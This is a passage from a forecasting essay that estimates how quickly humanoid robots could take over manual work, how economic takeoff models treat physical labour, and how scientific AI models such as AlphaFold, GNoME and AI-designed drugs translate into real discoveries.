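If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, manufacturers would have built between 2 and 7.5 million humanoids by the end of 2030. A robot that works 20 hours a day works 7,300 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time worker, so at human speed it replaces about 3.7 workers. The 20-hour day assumes quick battery swaps, because most humanoids now run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey.

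| Output at the end of 2030 | Robots built by then | Workers replaced at human speed | Workers replaced at a quarter of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million a year | 1.9 million | 7 million | 1.8 million |
| 3 million a year | 3.1 million | 11 million | 2.8 million |
| 5 million a year | 4.5 million | 16 million | 4.1 million |
| 10 million a year | 7.5 million | 27 million | 6.8 million |

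If 2 billion people do manual work, even the best case covers only 1.4% of their hours three years after the shock.

Covering half of those hours would take about 270 million robots at human speed, or 1.1 billion at a quarter of human speed. If output reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, with each robot lasting three years, the number in use would pass 270 million in mid-2035, about seven and a half years after the shock, and 1.1 billion in mid-2037, about nine and a half years after it. Starting from 3 million a year would add less than two years. The wait would be shorter if other types of robot could do some of the work.

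By then, factories would be making about 220 million or 870 million humanoids a year, compared with the roughly 90 million cars that carmakers produce now. Todd thinks converted car plants could, perhaps in under five years, be making a billion robots a year. He gets this figure by dividing the total weight of the cars made each year by the weight of a robot, then halving the result. But a robot has far more motors and precision joints per kilogram than a car, so weight is a poor measure of how easily a plant could switch.

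### Installation and support

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people wrongly expect supply chains, installation and customer support to "just happen" once a product works. He thinks even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and technologies that reshaped the economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use. Brooks has co-founded several robot companies, including iRobot. His current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots to warehouses, so it competes with humanoids for some customers.

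His self-driving example starts with a demonstration in 1987, decades before the technology was ready, so it is weaker evidence about a robot that already works. The evidence from 2026 supports him on deployment but not on manufacturing. Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China* (2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot took about a year to go from 1,000 robots to 5,000, then three months to reach 10,000. The same article quotes a robot-hand company's founder, who estimates that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 did real work.

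Installation could also require more people than manufacturing. If setting up each robot took a technician 40 hours, installing 10 million robots a year would need 200,000 full-time technicians. Denain and Rivière estimate that the factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

The main reply to Brooks is that robots could help build robots. Denain and Rivière leave this out of their estimates because it would matter only after the first few waves of production. Todd guesses that advanced AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. Replacing the assembly staff would save little, because a small staff could make many robots. The larger gains would come from robots that make reducers, build factories around the clock, or install other robots. A fall in the technician hours needed per installation would be the clearest sign that Brooks's objection was weakening.

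## The physical lag in economic and takeoff models

The factory and cost estimates start from a robot that already works. Economic models of AI usually start earlier, from AI that can do cognitive work, and calculate how output grows from there. The time between that AI and machines doing most physical work is the physical lag. It has two parts:

physical lag = wait for capable robots + time to build and install them

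Some models leave physical work out, and some add a delay after AI arrives. Others treat physical work as a share of tasks that AI cannot do, or include a separate growth process for robots. It helps to check first how a model defines its AI milestone, because if robot control counts as cognitive work, the wait for capable robots can be included in the time before the milestone instead of appearing as a physical delay.

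### Left out, or added as a delay

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, leaves physical work out of its current model, which predicts when AI will automate coding and then AI research. One of the model's milestones, as Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes it, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Much of the model's evidence comes from METR's time horizons for software tasks. It doesn't represent factories or the wider economy, so it has no parameter for the physical lag. A reader who wants a date for robots has to estimate that lag separately and add it to the model's dates.

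*AI 2027*, a scenario the same group published in April 2025, includes robots in its story but does not model them with an equation. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at all cognitive work around the end of 2027, and converted car plants make robots in large numbers during 2028. Superintelligent AI works out how to make capable robots almost immediately, and building them takes about a year. The scenario justifies that speed by comparing it with wartime factory conversions. Denain and Rivière's estimates also draw on wartime cases, but allow three years for such a build-up.

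Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how automation changes investment and growth. It includes adjustment costs, which affect building time by making it more expensive to expand capital quickly than slowly. Its stated AI inputs are compute and algorithms, not robot data, so if its tasks include physical ones, enough compute would automate plumbing just as it automates accounting. Users set the parameters in an online sandbox, so there is no single value to quote. A forecaster can raise the adjustment costs and see how much this delays the acceleration in growth.

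### Physical work as a share of tasks

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. His key input is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithm quality. His best guess is that automating every cognitive task takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%. In his simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% was about three years.

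*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate production functions for goods and services, for hardware research and for software research, each combining capital, labour and effective compute. Machines and equipment do a fixed share of the tasks in the model, and neither people nor AI can take these over. For hardware research, Davidson set the share of capital at 0.3. The cost data he used put labour's share at 65%, or perhaps as high as 90%, depending on how the costs are classified.

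The definition of a cognitive task matters more for robots. The full *Takeoff speeds report* counts anything that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, that includes interpreting what they see and hear, planning the repair and deciding what to do "second by second". A robot policy also chooses movements in this way. AI that can do all cognitive tasks could therefore already control a plumbing robot, and the three years include the wait for such a policy.

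Davidson's simulation is driven by compute and algorithms and has no data input, so it cannot show delays from collecting data. On the Xiaomi curve, going from 75% to 99% success takes 45,000 times as much data. Davidson lists the omission of data as a limitation and says it could make the transition slower or faster. He lengthened his estimates by about 30% to allow for several omissions, including data collection and delays in putting AI to use, but this adds only about one year to a three-year median.

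The simulation also leaves out the time companies need to adopt AI. One year before AI can automate all cognitive tasks, the simulation's median doubling time for world output is 0.7 years. Davidson says that such growth rates are too high because of this omission.

### How tightly physical work limits output

Economists describe a bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. A common formula is

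output = [s × P^ρ + (1 − s) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

P is physical work, C is cognitive work, and both equal 1 today. The share of physical work, s, is 30% in this example. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

output = 1 ÷ (0.3/P + 0.7/C)

If physical work stays at 1, doubling cognitive work multiplies output by 1.5, and increasing it tenfold multiplies output by 2.7. Unlimited cognitive work multiplies output by at most 3.3, because the second term falls to zero and 1 ÷ 0.3 remains. At an elasticity of 0.25, the limit is 1.5.

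These limits assume that nobody changes jobs. If AI took over all cognitive work and every displaced worker moved to physical work, physical work would also rise 3.3-fold. The table shows both limits, assuming that 30% of workers are also in physical jobs and that the displaced workers are as productive there as existing workers.

| Elasticity | Maximum output, nobody moves | Maximum output, everyone moves |
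|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 0.67 | 11 times | 37 times |
| 0.8 | About 120 times | About 410 times |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit. Small changes in the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI, therefore determine whether physical work is a severe or mild constraint.

Davidson uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.67 (ρ = −0.5) between tasks that AI has automated and tasks that people still do. He sets a separate limit for capital. If AI did all cognitive work in unlimited amounts and the stock of machines did not grow, he thinks GDP would rise about sixfold, which he calls a "wild guess". The *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold. With a 30% physical share, these figures correspond to elasticities of about 0.6 and 0.54. His equivalent limit for hardware research is about 100-fold, or an elasticity of about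 0.79.

The limit also depends on the physical share. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 1 divided by that share, so a share of 10% would allow a tenfold rise. Neither the elasticity nor the share comes from robot experiments.

### Weak links in past growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones and his co-authors use the same kind of formula to study automation. In a weak-link model, the elasticity is below 1, so total output depends increasingly on the tasks that improve most slowly. Davidson's model draws on earlier work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

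Jones and Tonetti (2026) use data from key sectors of the US economy to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They find that machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Over 30 years, a 3-point advantage multiplies a machine's productivity relative to a person's by about 2.4.

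Jones and Tonetti call their figures preliminary. In their January draft, they used a slightly different comparison and found a gap of at least 5 points, which compounds to a factor of 4.3 over 30 years.

The model has no separate parameter for robots. Tasks in producing goods and in producing ideas both move to machines over time, so the physical lag is a result of the model rather than an input. The model is calibrated on historical data, which cover tractors, machine tools and computers as well as anything like a modern robot. Using it to date physical automation assumes that robots will gain on people at a rate similar to that of past machines. Robots could gain faster with a generalist manipulation policy, or more slowly if much of the past gain came from computing.

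### Robots that build robots

The limits above apply while physical work stays scarce, but they disappear if machines can do that work and build more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, outlines how this might happen in three stages.

**AI-directed human labour.** AI watches workers through cameras and microphones, gives them advice and reorganizes their factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the gains multiply to about ten times today's physical output:

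- More productive workers would double it. Studies suggest that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better-run companies would triple it. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- Office workers who move to manual jobs would double it again.

These factors probably overlap. The best firms may be more productive partly because they hire the best workers, and doubling the number of builders without adding cranes would not double what they build. In the elasticity example, even with unlimited cognitive work, a tenfold increase in output would require effective physical work to triple at an elasticity of 0.5 and to rise 6.7-fold at 0.25. The estimate therefore depends on AI greatly increasing what human physical workers can produce before robots take over.

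**Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots then replace human labour, and the number of robots doubles in about a year. One estimate of the doubling time starts from US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (misprinted as billions in the note). If all that value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because AI could run factories better and around the clock.

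They also calculate that a robot costing $100,000 and doing the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the time and cost of building new factories raises the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human cognitive labour lowers it to about one year.

That calculation depends heavily on what robots can do. The factor of six comes from assuming that a robot works three times as many hours as a person and is twice as productive per hour. A robot working the same long hours at a quarter of human speed would earn $30,000 a year and take more than three years to pay for itself. Even with capable robots, the appendix ends with a doubling time of "a few years", longer than the main text's figure of about one year.

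Growth in the number of robots speeds up if they become cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves from other industries to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the number of robots would double 30 times, a billionfold increase, in about six years. If the growth rate doubled after every five, the same increase would take about ten years.

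Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because fruit fly populations can double in days. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings in *When will AI transform the physical world?* Epoch AI calls biological comparisons weak evidence on their own, since nobody knows whether they apply to machines. Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive extrapolation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which suggests that the learning curve does not hold over that range. They also caution that a single type of equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back everything else.

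They expect physical automation to come after cognitive automation, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather, but they don't estimate how long it will be before robots are capable.

### An economy that copies itself

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates growth after full automation in much more detail. He is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, where Davidson wrote his takeoff report. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

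The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. A standard way to write the calculation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. A gives the materials and services used up per unit of output, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings needed per unit of output. The growth rate, g, is highest when people consume nothing and all remaining output goes into new capacity. Robots and computer chips replace workers, but the economy has to produce them along with its other goods.

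Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output about once a year. Changes in the assumptions have limited effects:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 US methods, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| Including construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

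Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not change the growth rate much, because they are a small part of total output. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since there would be no workers to staff additional factories. Binder thinks his estimate is conservative because companies would redesign production around robots, but he leaves out the rising cost of extracting raw materials.

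Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder as one of the people who suggested their capital-based method, so the two estimates of about a year are not independent.

Using a simpler version with 71 sectors, Binder estimates that total output would take several years to double after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so yearly doubling would not begin at once. He defines AGI as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. The earlier estimate for covering half of manual work with humanoids already assumed yearly doubling after 2030, so Binder's result supports that assumption but does not shorten the estimate.

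This result is compatible with the 3.3-fold limit in the elasticity example, because the limit holds while people must do the physical work and Binder's growth rate applies once robots can do it. The physical lag is largely the time it takes to get from the first condition to the second.

### Can AI that does every remote job run a robot?

Binder sets the wait for capable robots to zero. He argues that AI able to do every remote job can also operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and continual learning. He adds that hardware is not the obstacle, since people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks.

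If this is right, nobody needs to collect hundreds of millions of hours of robot data. But operating a robot by remote control is itself a remote job. If "every remote job" includes it, the premise is true by definition, and the data problem remains because it delays the date when AI meets that definition. A forecaster who combines Binder's growth rate with a predicted date for AI that can write software and do office work is assuming, without evidence, that there is no such delay.

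If the definition leaves out remote control, the premise is a testable claim about transfer. Two results support it. In *RoboDojo*'s simulated tests, expert operators did far better than the best policy on the same robots, so better control would help a great deal even without better hardware. In *RoboColosseum*, two frontier models that had not been trained on the tasks got further than specialized robot policies.

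The main evidence against this premise is that the same frontier models still failed at most tasks. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, yet this large advance in one kind of remote work has so far brought only modest skill with robots. Remote jobs also give little practice in judging force and friction. The premise may hold for AI that learns any new skill quickly, but strong performance on today's remote work is not enough to show that it does.

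### One task in 20

Binder also considers the case where robots can do almost every task. If people still have to do one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects that someone will probably have automated the remaining task by then.

The arithmetic is 1 ÷ (share of work that people still do). It gives a much smaller number when that share is large:

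| Work that people still do | Growth before workers run short |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 20% | 5-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold |

Warehouse picking was the only manipulation task that Rivière and Denain rated as in production, so Binder's reply applies to a later world in which robots have already learned most physical work. Predicting when that will happen requires scaling evidence.

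It also assumes that every freed worker can do the remaining task. If the last 5% is electrical work and only a quarter of the other workers can learn it and move to where it is needed, the hours available for it rise from 5% of the total to about 29%. Production can then grow nearly sixfold rather than 20-fold. If only a tenth can switch, production can grow about threefold, which takes about a year and a half at one doubling a year.

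Binder has a good answer to one version of the weak-link argument. People may always want human babysitters and singers, but building more factories requires neither. Only tasks in mining, construction, machining and assembly can stop machines from producing more machines. Weak links elsewhere would make the affected services expensive but would not stop physical output from growing.

He calls a few years of adoption delay a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether rapid growth will eventually happen, but a forecast of when physical automation will arrive has to include those years.

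### What robot evidence would change

| Model | Assumption about robots | What robot scaling evidence could change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's current model | None | Nothing, since the reader adds the lag |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligent AI quickly makes robots capable | The near-zero wait |
| *GATE* | Compute and algorithms drive automation | The compute needed for any physical tasks it includes |
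| Davidson | Choosing physical actions is cognitive work | The 10,000-fold compute gap and the missing data input |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines gain on people much as they did in the past | The rate of gain on physical tasks |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots can do all physical work once the second stage is complete | The date of that stage, and how fast robots pay for themselves |
| Binder | AI that does every remote job can run robots | The wait before rapid growth, but not the growth rate |

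The doubling times after full automation come from production and cost data, so a better robot scaling law would barely affect them. *AI 2027* and Binder's analysis assume a wait of zero. Davidson's three-year figure depends on scaling evidence, but that evidence comes mainly from language models and comparisons of brain size.

Epoch AI suggests replacing such assumptions with estimates of how long a specified number of AI workers, with specified abilities, would need to develop a particular technology. It knows of only one public example, Binder's design for a solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could double within weeks.

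The same method works for robot data. Suppose AI can do all office work but must still learn manipulation from recordings, and needs the 900 million hours implied by the Xiaomi curve. A million people wearing recording devices full-time would supply them in about five and a half months. Recruiting them, making the devices and training the model would take longer. But if money were plentiful and the curve held for other work, collecting the data would add a year or two to the lag rather than decades. The lag would be much longer if precise tasks need far more data than household chores, or if robots need data that people cannot record for them.

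## From scientific benchmarks to realized discoveries

A scientific model produces predictions, and most predictions never become realized discoveries. A forecaster can estimate how many do by multiplying the yield of each stage, meaning the share of candidates that pass it:

discoveries = candidates × prediction yield × synthesis or assay yield × confirmation yield × use yield

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 new molecules. Half have the predicted property, chemists manage to make a fifth of those, other laboratories confirm 40% of what the chemists make, and a tenth of the confirmed molecules end up in a product. That leaves four products. A perfect model would double the first yield to 100% and the number of products to eight. Perfecting any stage multiplies output by at most 1 divided by its current yield, so perfecting a model that is right 90% of the time adds at most 11%.

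The formula assumes that each stage can process everything that reaches it. When a stage is already at capacity, extra proposals help only if the model also ranks them well.

### What AlphaFold's score measured

Every two years since 1994, researchers have competed in CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Its main score averages the shares of a protein's amino acids (its building blocks) that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions.

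Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that, through 2016, the winning teams in CASP, a protein structure prediction competition, rarely averaged more than 40 out of 100. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level that CASP's assessors consider equivalent to an experimental result. Extrapolating from the scores through 2016 would not have predicted these gains.

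The score covers a protein's shape, and AlphaFold 2 typically predicts the default shape. But a drug designer often needs the shape a protein takes when a particular molecule binds to it. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison with around 100 experimental structures, which found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold 2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place.

Few fields have a training set like the Protein Data Bank. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure there before publishing a paper about it, so competing groups put their results in one public archive with common quality checks. Every entry also records the same kind of result, a measured structure, which is why CASP could grade predictions against measurements. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, conclude that AI can unlock progress on bottlenecks that are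 clearly defined and have existing data. Predicting whether a drug will help patients meets neither condition well, partly because drug companies don't have to disclose which compounds failed in their laboratories.

### What AlphaFold changed in biology

Google DeepMind's public database of predicted protein structures grew from about 360,000 entries to 214 million by 2022, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024). Experimenters have solved the structures of about 130,000 unique proteins, so the predictions increased the supply of structures more than a thousandfold. No later stage of the discovery process has grown at a comparable rate.

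Ampudia Vicente and Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimental structures than a baseline group of structural biologists, but published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, although the lab states in *Impacts of AI in science* that it kept full control of the methods and the report.

Hill and Stein counted all experimental structures and found that the rate of new deposits barely changed after the predictions became public in July 2021. Both results can be correct if the most productive researchers were the ones who adopted AlphaFold 2, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot rule this out. A forecast of total discoveries should use the nearly unchanged overall rate rather than the 45–49%.

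AlphaFold 2 did make some experiments easier. To work out a protein's shape from X-ray data, researchers prefer to start from a similar known structure. For proteins with no known relative, the share of structures solved this way rose by 21 percentage points after the release, from just under 50%. The number of structures still stayed flat, which suggests something else limits it, such as growing the crystals or the number of trained people.

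The effect on basic research was larger. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold 2 with proteins that had one. Papers on the first group rose by 16–25% relative to the second, and by 35–40% by 2024. Part of this relative increase may come from scientists shifting their attention from the second group to the first.

Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests private. Still, a structure alone may not be enough to start a drug programme, because a company also needs evidence that the protein matters in a disease. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, and that approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

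Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found nearly 41,000 papers that cite the core AlphaFold 2 papers directly, and linked these to 607 patents and 267 clinical articles. That is about 15 patents and 7 clinical articles per 1,000 papers, which gives a rough idea of how much of the research has moved toward practical use. Some of the clinical articles are observational studies rather than trials.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

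As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). A forecast of the first approval depends on how "AI-designed" is defined, as the two leading candidates illustrate.

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib meets a strict definition of an AI-discovered drug because the company used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that, in a 71-patient trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) dosed the first patient in its final-stage trial in September.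 The trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks, and its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years under favourable conditions, which would be late 2029 at the earliest.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is much closer to approval. In two final-stage trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo and about 30% on an older pill, apremilast. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes another trial, in which 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on an approved drug that acts on the same protein. Takeda expects a US decision in the first quarter of 2027.

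The molecule came from a collaboration between Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, whose software combines physics simulation with machine learning. Takeda's announcement does not call it AI-designed. If regulators approve it, people will disagree about whether it counts as the first AI-designed drug, so forecasters should specify in the question whether it would count before regulators decide.

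Other candidates have dropped out. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested the approach had little effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that DSP-1181 had a good safety record in its first trial but went no further.

### A funnel for AI-designed drugs

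Drugs are the best worked example of a funnel because companies have to test them in a fixed order. Phase I mainly checks safety in a small group, Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug works, and Phase III confirms the result in a large group.

Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group counted 75 AI-discovered drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 with Phase I results succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 with Phase II results. ProMarket puts the historical success rates at about half in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. AI-discovered drugs have no Phase III record yet, so the consultants assumed the historical rate for that phase.

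The table does the same, using an illustrative 50% for Phase III and approval combined. With the historical rates, this gives an overall success rate of 10%, which matches the roughly 90% failure rate in Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026).

| Stage | Conventional yield | AI yield | Conventional drugs left of 100 | AI drugs left of 100 | Most that perfecting this stage could add for AI drugs |
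|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 50% | 87.5% | 50 | 88 | 1.14 times |
| Phase II | 40% | 40% | 20 | 35 | 2.5 times |
| Phase III and approval | 50% | 50% | 10 | 18 | 2 times |

In this calculation, AI-designed drugs are 75% more likely to reach patients, entirely because more of them pass Phase I. Even a perfect Phase I success rate would add only 14% more drugs, and more candidates now fail in Phase II than in any other phase.

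*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a good explanation of why AI might improve Phase I results more than Phase II results. Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body absorbs it safely, and AI has become good at designing molecules with the right properties. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps patients, and a better molecule won't help them if the idea about the disease is wrong.

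Part of the Phase I gain may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, partly answers this by comparing similar companies. AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a 75% Phase I success rate, well above that of their peers, and a similar Phase II rate to them. However, the comparison matches companies by type and size, not by how well scientists understood the target.

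The samples are also small. With 4 successes in 10, the true Phase II rate could plausibly be between 17% and 69%. That would put the share of AI drugs that reach patients between 7%, which is below the conventional 10%, and 30%.

This funnel can test the forecast that drug approvals will double. Roland reports that 79 new medicines reached patients worldwide in 2025. Doubling that at a yield of 17.5% would require about 450 more AI-designed drugs to enter Phase I each year. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs in trials. If all of them were just starting Phase I, about 20 would reach patients, or two a year over a decade. Even if the true number in trials were three times as high, AI-enabled drugs would add only about six approvals a year, and some of those would replace conventional drugs the same companies would otherwise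 have tested.

### GNoME's crystals

In materials science, predictions far outnumber attempts to make the predicted materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME model had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. Human Progress' *Google DeepMind researchers use AI tool to find 2mn new materials* quotes the Financial Times as saying that this is more than 45 times the number of such substances found in the history of science.

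Most of those crystals are not expected to be stable. A crystal is stable if no mixture of competing compounds has a lower energy. The 2.2 million passed this test against the compounds known before the project, but only about 380,000, or 17%, still passed when the comparison included the new crystals.

The developers trained GNoME by active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it will learn from next. GNoME proposed crystals, a standard quantum-mechanical simulation calculated their energies, and the results became training data for the next round. The hit rate (the share of proposals that the simulation confirmed as stable) rose from under 6% to over 80% when GNoME had a crystal's full structure, and from under 3% to 33% when it had only the chemical formula. With full structures, the improvement cut the simulations needed per stable crystal from about 17 to about 1.25.

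GNoME's prediction error also fell as a power law as its training data grew. The data came from simulation, so more could be generated with more computation. But the hit rate and this scaling law both describe how well the model agrees with the simulation, which ignores the effects of temperature and does not show how to make a crystal.

Cheetham and Seshadri, both experienced materials chemists, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many entries were minor variations on known materials, and others contained rare radioactive elements that make practical use unlikely. They proposed calling the entries compounds rather than materials, since a material should have some demonstrated use. They still considered the overall approach promising.

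Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by the paper's claims, and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736 by the paper's count). These crystals support the claim that GNoME can recognize stable crystals, but other laboratories made them without using its predictions. They are also a poor basis for estimating yield. Dividing 736 by the 380,000 predicted crystals gives 0.2%, but nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

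No public count exists of the crystals that chemists have made because GNoME predicted them, and no product is publicly known to contain one. One limit is the speed of synthesis, which automated laboratories such as Berkeley's A-Lab aim to increase. If 100 laboratories each attempted 100 crystals a year, they would need 38 years to attempt everything on GNoME's list of about 380,000 stable crystals. Chemists would therefore gain more from a model that picked the 1,000 most useful candidates than from another million stable ones.

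### The paper that MIT disavowed

In late 2024 a doctoral student at MIT released a paper that seemed to measure the later stages of this funnel. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported on 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed US company. After receiving an AI tool for designing materials, they supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. Economists, journalists and forecasters repeated these figures, partly because almost no other evidence linked scientific AI models to products.

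In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the paper's data, or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Forecasts should not use its figures, even as one estimate among several. Forecasters also need to check their secondary sources, since a survey article or growth model from early 2025 may have borrowed the figures.

Outsiders could not check the paper because the company was anonymous and its records were private. Hill and Stein used public databases, so another economist can repeat their count of protein structures. Most clinical claims about AI-designed drugs can be partly checked, because trials appear in public registers. But analysts decide which drugs count as AI-designed, and companies have an incentive to use the label.

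### Do larger scientific models keep improving?

Among protein language models, larger ones do not always do better on tasks that scientists care about.

ProteinGym is a benchmark built from laboratory measurements of how mutations change what a protein does. A model ranks the mutations without training on those measurements, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and the measured one, where 1 is perfect. Meta's ESM2 models stop improving early on this test as they get larger. The version with 650 million parameters scores about 0.41, and the version with 15 billion scores about 0.40. Smaller models that also use protein structures or sequences of related proteins reach about 0.5.

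The larger ESM2 models kept improving at predicting protein structure, so the plateau depends on the task. One likely reason is that these models learn which sequences are common in nature, which helps more with predicting a protein's shape than with predicting whether a particular mutation will make an enzyme work better. A larger model that fits natural sequences more closely doesn't necessarily predict the effects of mutations better.

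Profluent, a US company that designs proteins, has the best evidence for continued gains from larger models. In 2025 it reported that larger versions of its ProGen3 model, with up to 46 billion parameters, generated proteins that worked in the laboratory across a wider range of families. The larger models also improved more after further training on laboratory measurements. Profluent sells the results of such models, but it tested the proteins in experiments rather than relying on benchmark scores. These results suggest that size helps most when a developer also has measurements of the property it wants, so the cost of collecting data still matters.

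A 2025 Epoch AI report extrapolates progress on biology benchmarks to 2030. Epoch AI expects models to solve existing tests of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, such as PoseBusters, within a few years. Predicting how any two proteins bind to each other will probably take longer, and Epoch AI is less certain about when.

AlphaFold 3 placed a small molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position in about 76% of PoseBusters cases, so a perfect score would multiply the yield of that step by at most about 1.3. The step also comes years before Phase II. Bloomberg Law puts the average length of trials at about a decade, so a drug that enters trials in 2028 with the help of a better model would typically reach patients around 2038. Biology benchmarks that models solve before 2030 are therefore unlikely to change the number of approvals much before the mid-2030s unless trials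 also become faster.

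## Specialized science models or language-model agents

PoseBusters and similar benchmarks measure specialized models. A forecaster could instead extend the trend for language-model agents, and the two trends diverge quickly. If training compute kept growing at recent rates for four years, it would rise about 23-fold for specialized protein models and 580-fold for frontier models.

### How each could speed up science

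A specialized model replaces a measurement or a slow simulation with a prediction, as AlphaFold does for protein shapes and GNoME for crystals. Its predictions are limited to the kinds of questions its data covers, and extra compute helps little once the model has learned what that data contains.

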